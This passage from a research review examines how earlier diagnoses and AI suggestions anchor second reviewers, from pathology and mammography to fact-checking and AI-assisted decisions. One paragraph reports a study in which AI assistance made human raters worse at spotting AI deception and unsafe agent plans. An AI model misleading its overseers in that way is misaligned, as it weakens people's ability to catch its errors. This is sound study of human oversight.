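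The effect could be larger or smaller in ordinary practice. AJMC's *Second Opinions Likely Influenced by Initial Dermatopathology Diagnosis* (2022) says the trial might understate it because participants who had kept notes from the first round could have relied on them, and because people may be less open to influence in a test. But Kathleen Kerr, the trial's senior author, suggests in the University of Washington's *Pathologists giving second opinions are influenced by knowledge of first diagnosis* that the effects were large because these biopsies are so hard to diagnose. That fits the evidence that knowledge of a question reduces anchoring.

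Doctors may also agree with a colleague out of courtesy. In The Medical Republic's *Should doctors be blinded to first opinions?*, Elmore says clinicians reported being more likely to settle on the first diagnosis when they knew it, because they didn't want to upset the person who gave it.

Elmore also says there that knowing the first diagnosis lowers accuracy. The trial does not establish this for ordinary second opinions, because participants only saw diagnoses that differed from their own blind ones. Participants who had been right therefore always saw a wrong diagnosis, and any influence would turn some correct diagnoses into incorrect ones. In practice, a first opinion is often right, and following it can correct a mistake.

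The relative risks also do not show that participants gave the other diagnosis too much weight, since they had every reason to think it was the ordinary opinion of an equally qualified colleague.

### Why average accuracy can stay the same

Kerr, Longton and colleagues (2022), in *Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions*, tested first opinions that were not selected for disagreement. They used 100 biopsies, 20 from each of the five classes, and compared single readers with two kinds of three-person panel. In the blind panels, three dermatopathologists worked independently. In the informed panels, the second reader saw the first reader's diagnosis, and the third saw both. A panel's diagnosis was the class that at least two members chose, or the middle of their three choices if all differed.

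Single readers were right 65.3% of the time. Both kinds of panel did better, and by nearly the same amount:

| | Blind panels | Informed panels |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's diagnosis correct | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| All three readers chose the same class | 49.9% | 59.8% |
| All three readers chose different classes | 9.4% | 4.6% |
| All three readers agreed, among panels that were wrong | 19.0% | 29.9% |

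The two kinds of panel were also similarly accurate on the 45 hardest cases and when Kerr and colleagues merged the five classes into three. But informed readers agreed with each other more often, as one would expect if they had followed earlier diagnoses.

An example shows how both can be true. Suppose two doctors are each right about 65 of the same 100 cases. They disagree on 40, and the first doctor is right in 20 of those and the second in the other 20. The second doctor then sees the first diagnosis and adopts it in half of the disagreements, without being able to tell which diagnoses are right.

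| Number of cases out of 100 | Second doctor blind | Second doctor informed |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 45 | 55 |
| Only the first doctor right | 20 | 10 |
| Only the second doctor right | 20 | 10 |
| Both wrong, with the same diagnosis | 15 | 25 |

The second doctor is right 65 times either way, because seeing the first opinion corrects 10 mistakes and causes 10 new ones. But it also halves the number of disagreements and adds 10 shared errors. A blind second doctor contradicts 20 of the first doctor's 35 mistakes, while an informed one contradicts only 10. If the clinic re-examines cases only when its doctors disagree, it loses half of its chances to catch a mistake.

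The Elmore trial, by contrast, made new mistakes much more likely than corrections. If its participants were right about 65% of the time without seeing another opinion, as Kerr's single readers were, then at least 65% of the diagnoses they later saw were wrong, compared with about 35% of ordinary first opinions.

Copying should still make a panel somewhat less accurate, because a majority vote works best when its members make independent mistakes. If there are two possible diagnoses and three independent readers are each right 65% of the time, the majority is right 72% of the time. If the second reader adopts the first reader's diagnosis in half of their disagreements, the majority's accuracy falls to 68%. Kerr and colleagues found no such loss, but they could easily have missed one of that size. Their 95% interval for the blind panels runs from 66.3% to 72.1%, and they did not randomly assign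 readers to the two kinds of panel. The blind diagnoses came from 74 pathologists in an earlier study and the informed ones from 151 in a later study, although the two groups had similar backgrounds. Informed readers may also have followed correct diagnoses more readily than wrong ones, which would have made up for the loss.

The readers' confidence was little help in detecting shared errors. The third reader in an informed panel was 0.56 points more confident on a six-point scale after agreeing with both earlier readers than when there was any disagreement. That gap is substantial because about 90% of the ratings were 4, 5 or 6. Easy cases produce both agreement and confidence, so agreement may not have caused all the increase. But even when the diagnosis was wrong, readers tended to be more confident if they agreed.

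Kerr and colleagues worry that unanimity could create misplaced confidence. In their data, it seems to have been only slightly less trustworthy in the informed panels. Roughly 6% of all blind panels were unanimous and wrong, compared with 9% of informed panels, but informed panels were also more often unanimous and right. A unanimous blind panel was therefore right about 88% of the time, and a unanimous informed panel about 85%. The clearer problem is that informed panels were less likely to have a dissenter when they were wrong. When a blind panel reached a wrong diagnosis, at least one member dissented 81% of the time, compared with 70% for informed panels.

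A shared error could be serious. In one case that the experts had put in class V, 7 of the 16 informed panels arrived at class III or lower. Two of those seven were unanimous for class III, which covers severe abnormality and melanoma that has not yet invaded deeper tissue.

In everyday work, pathologists often mix blind and informed review. Most participants in Kerr and colleagues' study said that, as consultants, they read the first opinion after looking at the slides but before settling on a diagnosis. The Medical Republic quotes Nima Mesbah Ardakani, a dermatopathologist in Perth, who looks at the first opinion only after making his own diagnosis. In The Hospitalist, Ruifeng Guo of the Mayo Clinic objects to always withholding the first report, because it may contain critical information. This is a good reason to pass on the clinical details, but a clinic could share those and still withhold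 the diagnosis.

### Treatment advice and triage notes

A first opinion can also concern treatment, where there may be no single right answer. In *Do first opinions affect second opinions?* (2012), Vashitz, Pliskin and colleagues surveyed 172 orthopaedic surgeons and 160 neurologists in Israel. Each doctor read eight made-up cases and chose between more and less interventionist treatments. One group in each specialty learned what another physician had advised, and a control group did not.

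When the other physician had suggested more intervention, the surgeons' odds of choosing a more interventionist option were 1.44 times those of the control group (95% interval 1.12 to 1.85). The effect was statistically significant in four of the eight cases. Among neurologists the odds ratio was 1.09, which was not significant. Experience made no difference in either specialty.

The gap between neurologists and surgeons could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that neurologists resist first opinions. The interval for the neurologists' odds ratio runs from 0.81 to 1.46, which just includes the surgeons' 1.44. The cases also differed, since each specialty answered its own questionnaire.

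The survey also found that surgeons chose more conservative treatment when the patient intended to consult someone else afterwards (Vashitz, Davidovitch and Pliskin, 2010, *Are Second-Opinions Objective?*, an earlier report on the same doctors). Anchoring can't explain this, because those surgeons had no proposed answer to anchor on. They may have been more cautious because another doctor would review their advice. Knowing that another doctor has seen or will see the patient can therefore change a judgment, whatever that doctor thinks.

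All of these doctors knew they were taking part in research. In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) looked for a similar influence in the records of American emergency departments for veterans. They examined 108,019 visits between 2011 and 2018 by patients with congestive heart failure who arrived short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a pulmonary embolism. Before the doctor saw the patient, a triage nurse had entered a short reason for the visit, which mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of visits.

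Doctors tested 8.8% of the patients for an embolism when the note mentioned heart failure and 13.4% when it did not, after adjustment for differences between the patients. When the note mentioned heart failure, the embolism tests they did perform came 15.5 minutes later on average. Doctors also ordered blood tests for worsening heart failure in 78.0% of those visits, compared with 71.1% of the others.

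Of the patients whose note mentioned heart failure, 1.2% turned out to have an embolism within 30 days, compared with 1.1% of the others, so the mention was not a good reason to test them less. All of the patients had heart failure, so doctors learned little about their medical history from the mention. Ly and colleagues conclude that the note probably drew doctors' attention away from an embolism and delayed its diagnosis.

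The evidence that patients with heart failure in the note were tested less is stronger than the evidence that they were diagnosed later. Only about 4,400 visits had heart failure in the note, and the unadjusted rate of embolisms found in the emergency department during those visits was 0.05%, or about two patients, compared with about eleven at the rate for the other visits. The 30-day figures are also too imprecise to show that the two groups had equal risk. Their interval is consistent with up to a fifth fewer embolisms among patients with heart failure in the note, which could justify some of the reduction in testing.

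Nurses also did not write "heart failure" at random. They may have known that a patient's heart failure often flared up, or seen signs that the database did not record. Patients who blamed their heart may have told both the nurse and the doctor, in which case the patient, not the note, influenced the doctor. Ly and colleagues acknowledge these possibilities. Their results fit anchoring but are weaker evidence of cause than the dermatopathology trial.

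### Double reading of mammograms

Breast screening gives far more data on second opinions, because two readers routinely examine the same images. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied 1,119,191 women at 43 English screening centres. Each reader decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. For about a third of the women, the software hid the first reader's decision from the second reader, who could see it for the rest.

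Second readers of mammograms were more likely to recall a woman if they could see that the first reader had done so. For women at their first screening, they agreed with a recall 74.7% of the time when they could see it and 69.8% of the time when they could not. When the first reader had not recalled a woman, seeing that decision made no difference, and second readers recalled 2.3% of first-time attenders whether or not they could see it. This may be because first readers pass about 95% of mammograms, so the second reader learns little from seeing another pass. A recall is rarer and suggests there is something to find in the image.

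When two readers at an English centre disagreed, a third reader or a group arbitrated. If both chose recall, most centres called the woman back without arbitration, so a second reader who followed a mistaken recall could remove the chance to overturn it. After arbitration, centres recalled 3.96% of women under blind second reading and 4.16% under informed second reading, a difference of about 200 per 100,000 women screened. Of the women recalled, 22.1% had cancer under blind reading and 20.6% under informed reading. Screening found cancer in about the same share of all women, 0.88% under blind reading and 0.86% under informed reading.

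Blinding can't be the only cause of the lower recall rate, because first readers, who had no earlier decision to copy, also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blind (5.09% compared with 5.35%). Cooper and colleagues suggest that first readers may behave differently when they know a colleague will see their decision, or that the centres that used blinding differed in other ways. The second explanation is hard to exclude because most centres used one method throughout. However, the recall rate was also lower under blind reading at the six centres that used both methods, which is some evidence that differences between centres don't fully explain the result.

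Blinding *raised* the recall rate in a Dutch comparison by Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015), described by Cooper and colleagues. The system recalled every woman about whom the readers disagreed. Blind reading led to recalls for 3.3% of women, compared with 2.9% under informed reading. It also caught 83.1% of cancers instead of 75.5%, but produced more false alarms.

The two countries' results are compatible because the countries handled disagreements differently. Blind second readers would be expected to disagree with the first reader more often in both, but a disagreement led to further tests in the Netherlands and to a third opinion in England, which could dismiss the first reader's concern. When the Dutch researchers later had a third reader settle the disagreements, the recall rate was 2.2% under blind reading and 2.3% under informed reading. The benefit of keeping a second reader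 blind therefore depends on how an organisation handles disagreements.

An independent second reader can find cancers that the first one missed. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, studied 99,013 mammograms in a system where both readers worked blind. The first readers' recalls led to 616 cancer diagnoses. The second readers recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer. The study shows what a blind second reader adds to a single reading, but it had no comparison group of second readers who knew the first reader's opinion.

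Asking second readers to decide before looking at the first reader's report is a weaker safeguard than hiding the report. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* describes a Dutch practice in which second readers tried to reach their own decision before seeing the first report. According to the paper, knowing the report may still have influenced them.

### Second marking of examinations

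Universities often have a second person check the marks on examination scripts. In double-blind marking, two markers grade a script without seeing each other's grades. In moderation, the second marker sees the first marker's grade and decides whether to change it. Garry, McCool and O'Neill, in *Are Moderators Moderate?*, compared the two methods in an experiment with politics exams. Moderators' grades were closer to the first marker's than two independent markers' grades were to each other. Garry and colleagues attribute this to anchoring and suggest that double-blind marking is more objective and reliable, although it costs more.

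Another explanation for the finding is that moderators often have a different task from markers. Durham University's *Moderation Examples* describes a moderator, Anne, who would have given several essays different marks but finds her colleague's marks fully justifiable. She correctly leaves them alone, because her job is to check for systematic faults in the marking. Her own judgment of the essays hasn't changed, but the final marks alone would look the same as if she had been anchored.

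Closer agreement between markers doesn't make the marks more accurate. If the first marker gives an essay 58 and a second marker who hadn't seen that mark would give it 66, a moderator who keeps the 58 hides an eight-point disagreement without settling which mark is better. This matters most near a grade boundary, and universities sometimes direct extra marking there. The University of Oxford's *Moderated marking guidelines* (2025) describe a form of second marking that covers only a sample of scripts, typically all fails, scripts at each borderline and at least 10% of each first marker's work.

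An experimenter could separate anchoring from the effect of the moderator's narrower task by asking all second markers for their own grade and showing the first grade to a random half of them.

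## What happens when people review an AI system's answer?

Reviewers seem to give an AI system's answer at least as much weight as they give a person's. In the pooled experiments on advice, people moved 32% to 48% of the way towards an adviser's estimate, depending on how good the adviser sounded. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which family doctors estimating cancer risk moved about 54% of the way towards an AI program's figure. They report a similar number, 0.51, for their own 28 pathology experts. But the tasks differ too much for a close comparison, and the 0.51 is not an ordinary weight of advice.

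### Pathologists and a tumour-cell program

Rosbach and colleagues calculated the 0.51 by dividing the distance a pathologist moved from the first estimate by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the program's number, ignoring the direction of movement. When the final estimate falls between the first estimate and the program's number, the result equals the weight of advice. For example, a pathologist who goes from 40 to 54 after seeing a 60 scores 14/(14 + 6), or 0.7. But a pathologist who moves away from the program's number, from 40 to 35, scores 5/(5 + 25), or 0.17, although the weight of advice would be −0.25.

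This matters because the pathologists made their second estimates two weeks after the first and would probably have given somewhat different figures anyway, so someone who ignored the program would still score above zero. The team's statistical model, which gave the program's estimate a weight of 0.44 and the pathologist's own a weight of 0.55, takes direction into account but has a related problem. A second look can bring a poor first estimate closer to the truth, and therefore closer to a fairly accurate program's estimate, even if the pathologist never sees that estimate. The dermatopathology trial allowed for such changes by including repeat cases with no earlier diagnosis. Rosbach and colleagues had no such cases, so both 0.44 and 0.51 may overstate the program's influence.

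With the program's help, the average estimate was about 12 points from the reference value instead of 14. The benefit was less clear where an estimate can affect treatment. Direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells, and in 67 of 560 assessments the pathologists moved their estimate across that threshold to agree with the program. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and made a new one in 38 (the 7% mentioned earlier). This difference could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that the program improved the decisions it changed.

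More experienced pathologists relied on the program less. On the same 0-to-1 scale, reliance fell by 0.06 from each of four experience bands to the next, so it was 0.18 lower for those with over 15 years than for those with under 5. Only two of the 28 pathologists had under 5 years of experience, so the estimate for novices is weak.

Pathologists who were surer of their unaided estimates relied on the program slightly less (0.03 per point on a five-point confidence scale, at the edge of statistical significance), while those who were surer of their aided estimates had relied on it more (0.08 per point). Rosbach and colleagues suggest that confidence when using AI may increase reliance on it. Reliance is at least as likely to increase confidence, because someone who has just adopted the program's figure has a second opinion supporting their answer.

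### The loss of "I don't know"

Reviewers can also decline to answer, and AI advice makes people much less willing to do so. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that a language model would probably get wrong, and the model they used almost always got them wrong.

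In the first two of five experiments, people declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions without AI, but 6% and 3% when they could ask the AI for an answer. In the other three, which also tested payment, some participants gained ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
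|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2: advice on request, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2: with payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3: advice on request, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3: with payment and a reminder at each question | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4: automatic advice, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4: with payment and a reminder at each question | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People who had the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up answers they would have got right without it. They were also much more confident. In experiment 2, average confidence without payment was 30 out of 100 for people without AI and 76 for people with it.

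Payment helped only a little. In experiment 3, it reduced requests for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of a possible six, and people with AI got more answers right. In experiments 3 and 4, payment also made people with AI about six percentage points more likely to decline. They still declined far less often than people without AI, and this cost them money. Based on the figures for experiment 3, paid participants lost about half a cent per question without AI and six cents with it.

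Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was nearly always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Under the payment rule, answering pays more on average than declining whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Someone who believes that an AI system is right about films 70% of the time should therefore adopt its answer and never decline. The experiments show how much harm wrong advice does when nothing marks it as wrong, but not whether people trusted the AI more than their past experience justified. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested what happens when the advice is usually right.

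### Advice from several systems

People might ask several AI systems in order to expose such mistakes. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 348 people advice from one, three or five systems. Each person made 50 predictions of one of three kinds: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet the partner again. Participants answered, saw the advice with short explanations, and answered again. Each system was right in exactly 70% of cases, and people's first answers were right in 64%.

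In two of the tasks, three AI systems helped people more than one did. Final accuracy in the income task was 73.7% with three systems and 70.6% with one, and median accuracy in the dating task was 68% with three and 64% with one. Five systems did not help significantly more than one in any task.

How far people followed the systems depended heavily on whether the systems agreed with each other. The table shows what people with three systems did when their own first answer differed from the systems' majority answer.

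| Task | Kept a correct first answer: all three against | Kept a correct first answer: two against one | Switched to a correct majority: all three agreed | Switched to a correct majority: two against one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

A single dissenting system made people much more likely to keep a correct answer, but also less likely to correct a wrong one. Tsuchiya and Baba describe the pull of unanimous advice as over-reliance and pressure to conform, but some of it is good reasoning. If three systems make independent mistakes and each is right 70% of the time, they are right in about 93% of the cases where they all agree, while the majority is right in 70% of the cases where they split two to one.

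The systems were decision trees, simple prediction programs that had all learned from the same 500 cases, so their mistakes weren't independent. Their agreement was therefore weaker evidence than it looked, and a reviewer couldn't tell how much weaker from three matching answers alone. The same problem arises if someone puts a question to three language models that have learned from much the same text.

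### Earlier experiments with planted errors

Older experiments mostly measured how often people accept errors that researchers inserted on purpose. In the student-performance study, which Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues first reported in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), the 47 online workers contradicted 48% of the deliberately reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds per student and 67% when they had 25 seconds. They contradicted only about 10% of the other predictions, whatever the time limit. The effect of time was barely statistically significant.

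Rosbach and colleagues found something similar with a ten-second countdown, which raised reliance from 0.48 to 0.54. But there were 19 harmful reversals both with and without the countdown.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that time pressure has no effect on anchoring in ordinary estimation questions. One possible explanation is that someone guessing the height of a redwood has nothing to examine, whereas the workers had a student's record and the pathologists had an image. Extra time would then help because people use it to examine the case, not to adjust further from the number.

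Rastogi and colleagues also tested whether people with limited time do better when they spend more of it on predictions the AI is unsure about. Workers got 25 seconds for those and 10 seconds for the rest. Overall performance was about the same as under the other ways of dividing the time. When workers were also told how confident the AI was, they rejected more of its wrong, low-confidence predictions, but they rejected more correct ones too.

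*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, calls a study by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

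| Radiologists' experience | Rating correct when the suggestion was correct | Rating correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gaps are large, but they reflect both the harm from wrong suggestions and the help from correct ones. The figures don't show how often the radiologists would have been right unaided. The setting also encouraged trust, since ten correct suggestions in a row are good evidence that a product works.

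*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a small later study, supplies the missing comparison. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers gave the lowest suspicion rating in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Experience reduced reliance in all three medical studies, and in this one it seems to have removed the effect of false findings, though nine readers are too few to establish that.

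### Trust, effort and blame

People can agree with an AI system for several reasons besides anchoring, and counts of agreement don't distinguish them. The model that Rastogi and colleagues use to define anchoring makes the difficulty clear. In a simplified form, a worker judges a student's chances by

odds of passing = odds from the student's record × (odds from the AI's prediction)^β

where β is 1 for a rational worker and greater than 1 for an anchored one. Suppose the record makes failing three times as likely as passing, and the AI predicts a pass. A worker who believes the AI is right 85% of the time takes its prediction as odds of 85 to 15 in favour of passing, or 5.7 to 1. Dividing by 3 leaves 1.9 to 1, so the worker predicts a pass. A worker who believes the AI is right 70% of the time has odds of only 2.3 to 1 from the prediction, which the record outweighs, and predicts a fail.

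Now suppose this more sceptical worker is anchored, with a β of 1.5. The AI's prediction then counts as 3.6 to 1, so the combined odds are 1.2 to 1 and the worker predicts a pass, as the trusting worker does. This supports Collins's objection that the workers in the student-performance study may simply have trusted the 85% accuracy they were told about.

Saving effort can also be reasonable. Suppose an AI system is wrong in 5 of 100 cases, a careful check takes four minutes, and the reviewer would catch three of the five mistakes. Checking everything takes 400 minutes, or more than two hours for each mistake caught. That is worthwhile for cancer diagnoses but perhaps not for product descriptions. If people rely on the AI partly to save effort, they should rely on it less when accuracy pays better. Marcoccia and colleagues found a modest drop in reliance, though a reward of ten cents may have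 been too small to show the full effect.

A reviewer may also agree with a recommendation because departing from it is personally risky. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a person who suffers an extra loss when a mistake goes against the recommendation. For example, a judge who releases a defendant against a program's advice may face a backlash if the defendant commits another crime. They add that the extra loss could be psychological, because people feel losses more keenly than gains and may measure both from the recommendation.

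The model can be applied to a doctor deciding whether to order a test. Say that an unnecessary test costs 1 and a missed disease costs 9. Testing is then the better choice when the chance of disease exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If a program recommends the test, and the doctor would suffer an extra loss of 10 for skipping it and missing the disease, the threshold becomes

1 / (1 + 9 + 10) = 5%

A doctor who puts the risk at 7% after taking the recommendation into account now orders a test that isn't worth doing. Blame can also lead to too little testing. If the program advises against the test, and blame adds 1 to the doctor's loss from an unnecessary test, the threshold rises to (1 + 1)/(1 + 9 + 1), or 18%, so a patient with a 15% risk goes untested.

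In both cases the doctor's estimate of the risk is sound, so better information about the program's accuracy wouldn't help. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest changing the program instead. If people are afraid to overrule one kind of recommendation, the program should give it less often. It could also give no recommendation when its prediction is least certain, which loses some information but frees the doctor to act on what only the doctor knows. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how large the extra loss is in practice, but it cites Albright (2023), which found that recommendations changed how judges weighed risks in bail decisions.

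### An experiment to separate the causes

An experimenter could separate these causes by showing pathologists the same number and changing one other condition at a time. If an accurate program and a mediocre one both give 60% for certain images, the experimenter can truthfully attribute the 60% to either program. The experimenter could also ask some pathologists for anonymous estimates, paying them for accuracy, and ask others to sign a report in their own name.

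| Possible cause | What the experimenter varies at random | Result that would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Whether pathologists draw a high or a low number from a bag before estimating, with no program involved | Anonymous estimates move towards the drawn number |
| Trust | Whether the 60 comes from the accurate or the mediocre program | Anonymous estimates are closer to 60 when it comes from the accurate one |
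| Saved effort | Whether a tool makes it quick to count the cells | Pathologists rely less on the 60 when counting is quick |
| Blame | Whether departing from the program's number leads to an audit | Signed reports move closer to 60, while anonymous estimates don't |

The causes may still interact. For instance, a pathologist who trusts the program has less reason to count cells, so the experimenter would need to test some conditions in combination. To tell whether pathologists trusted the programs too much, the experimenter would also need to compare the weight they gave the programs' answers with the best weight, calculated from the programs' and the pathologists' actual errors.

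Marcoccia and colleagues ran part of such an experiment by varying payment and access to advice. They say their results don't show whether people trusted the AI, found it easier to commit to an answer because one was available, or mistook fluent writing for knowledge.

### What the reviewer sees

The form of a suggestion also affects how often people accept it when it is wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), online raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were factually accurate. An AI program had already searched the web for each sentence, selected quotations, reasoned about the claims, and given a verdict and a confidence score. Separate groups of raters saw different parts of this output. The main analysis covers the 280 sentences on which the program was least confident. The program judged 60.5% of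 these correctly, a lower share than the unaided raters did.

| What raters saw | Effect when the program's verdict was right | Effect when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and selected quotations | Better (79.3% correct, compared with 71.3% unaided) | No significant change (64.0%, compared with 61.5%) |
| Verdict only | Better | No significant change |
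| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict, with or without confidence | Better (84% to 86% correct) | Worse |
| Two opposing arguments, each with its own verdict | No significant change | No significant change |

The full explanation helped most when the program was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. This fits theories of anchoring in which reasons make a proposed answer harder to resist. Confidence scores didn't protect people either, although the program never reported more than 62% confidence on these sentences, which was low enough to suggest caution. Raters also did slightly worse with the bare verdict when it was wrong, and groups of about 72 people could have been too small to reveal a real effect, so the bare verdict may not be as safe as it looks.

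Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with no help, and only quotations without a verdict significantly raised overall accuracy. This result is promising but uncertain, because even if none of the nine worked, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one result this strong. When Jain and colleagues repeated the test with raters who had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and the full output with verdict and confidence left raters less accurate than no help. They conclude that the best form of help changes as reviewers improve.

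They also tried accepting the program's verdict on most sentences and sending only the low-confidence ones to people. The program alone was right 87.7% of the time. The combination was right 89.3% of the time with unaided raters and 91.3% with raters who saw quotations. But the raters who saw quotations worked after the unaided ones. When practised raters later worked without help, the combination reached 90.3%, so practice probably accounts for some of the two-point gain.

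Another option is to show several possible answers, so that the reviewer has to choose. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), people saw the two most likely answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, each with a short explanation. On the questions where the model was least confident, human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Human accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model got right. The 5.3-point rise on the questions it got wrong was not statistically significant.

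A larger follow-up had less encouraging results. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception by an AI system and checking an AI agent's plans for danger. One form of help showed up to three candidate answers with reasons. Another split the question into parts and filled in the model's high-confidence answers. The figures below are for the majority answer of three raters.

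| | Unaided | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers: all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Candidate answers: questions the model had wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Question in parts: all questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Question in parts: questions the model had wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational and don't prove that the help caused the difference. People also identified fewer of the unsafe plans when they had help. They correctly identified 89.7% unaided, 81.2% when shown candidate answers and 84.9% when the question was split into parts.

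Offering people alternative answers did little to help them find the right one. In a test of whether a model was lying, when the answer the model ranked first was wrong but another candidate was right, only 11% of those who picked a candidate picked the right one. Shi and colleagues had shuffled the candidates and hidden the model's ranking, so the order of the list doesn't explain the result. The model's reasons for its first-ranked answer may have been more persuasive, or the same features of the case may have misled both the model and the people.

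## Does judging before disclosure remove the effect in people?

Changing what reviewers see of an AI system's answer has had mixed results. Another option is to show the answer later, as in two-step review, where reviewers make their own judgment first.

Whether judging before disclosure works depends on three things: whether the first judgment is independent of the proposal, whether the final judgment is too, and whether the final judgment is more accurate. Suppose a pathologist records 40% tumour cells, sees a colleague's estimate of 60% and settles on 50%. Only the 40 is independent of the colleague's estimate. The revision made the estimate less accurate if the true share is 42%, but removed most of the error if it is 55%. Neither case shows whether the pathologist would have ended closer to the truth by seeing the 60 from the start, which a hospital needs to know to choose between the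 two procedures.

A judgment recorded before the reviewer sees the proposed answer can still be careless or influenced. A reviewer who has seen a program's answers to thirty similar images may have started to judge images the same way, and one who knows the program's answer will follow may try less hard. The Israeli surgeons gave more cautious advice when the patient planned to see another doctor, even though they had seen no proposed answer.

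### Veterinary radiologists

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested both procedures on professionals doing familiar work. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to examine 40 X-ray images of dogs and mark which of 33 possible findings were present in each. An AI program gave a confidence score for every finding and flagged those that scored 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and flags from the start. The other eight marked the findings first, then saw the program's output and could change their answers.

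| | Informed review | Two-step review |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the program's | 91% | 89% |
| Marked a finding as present when the program flagged it | 71% | 65% |
| Marked a finding as present when the program did not flag it | 7% | 8% |
| Correct, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Correct when the program was right (findings with least expected disagreement) | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the program was wrong (same findings) | 62% | 66% |

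The gap between 91% and 89% understates the program's influence, because most findings were absent and easy to agree on. The program flagged only 11% of the findings, and on those the two groups differed by six percentage points.

The best evidence of undue influence comes from findings with scores close to 60%. A score of 61% is hardly stronger evidence than a score of 59%, so the flag gives a radiologist almost no new information. Yet the informed group marked 48% of findings that scored between 60% and 65%, and only 20% of those that scored between 55% and 59%. In the two-step group, the figures were 40% and 25%. Some of the difference between the two score ranges must come from the images, since the two-step group made its first judgments without seeing any flags and rarely changed them. The flag's effect on the informed group is therefore probably closer to 13 points (the informed group's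 28-point difference minus the two-step group's 15) than to 28.

The two-step group changed only 70 of its 10,560 judgments after seeing the program's output. That is about 5% of the judgments on which the radiologists had disagreed with the program. Most of the changes added a finding that the program had flagged and the radiologist had not marked. Together, the changes raised agreement with the program by about half a percentage point.

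The two-step group's final answers were nearly independent of the program, but mainly because the radiologists almost ignored its output. Withholding the output would have had much the same effect.

It is less clear whether the radiologists were wrong to ignore the program. The program was right on 94% of the findings, compared with 90% for the two-step group, but only 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who marked nothing would have been right on 93%. The program missed 18% of the findings that were present, compared with 17% for the two-step group, and raised false alarms on 6% of those that were absent, compared with 9%. The radiologists could therefore have gained most by withdrawing findings that the program had not flagged. They did so 18 times, and their final answers still contained roughly 900 false alarms. Some of those may have been reasonable differences of opinion,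 since the correct answer was whatever at least half of an earlier group of 10 to 13 radiologists had marked.

The last two rows of the table show what a clinic would trade by switching to two-step review. On the findings where Fogliato and colleagues expected the least disagreement, informed readers did two points better when the program was right and four points worse when it was wrong. If those differences are real, and *e* is the share of findings on which the program is wrong, informed review gives more correct answers as long as

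2 × (1 − *e*) > 4 × *e*

which holds when *e* is below one third. A clinic with an accurate program would then get more correct answers from informed review, unless the mistakes that two-step review prevents are much more costly than those it allows.

The sample is too small to rely on these numbers. When the program was wrong, the two groups' accuracy differed by four points, with standard errors of 2 and 4 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Fogliato and colleagues estimated before the study that they had only about a 60% chance of detecting a one-point difference in agreement. Their one-sided test for agreement gave p-values of 0.04 for all findings and 0.07 for flagged ones, and a two-sided test would roughly double both. With eight people in one group and eleven in the other, one or two unusually stubborn readers could also produce much of the gap.

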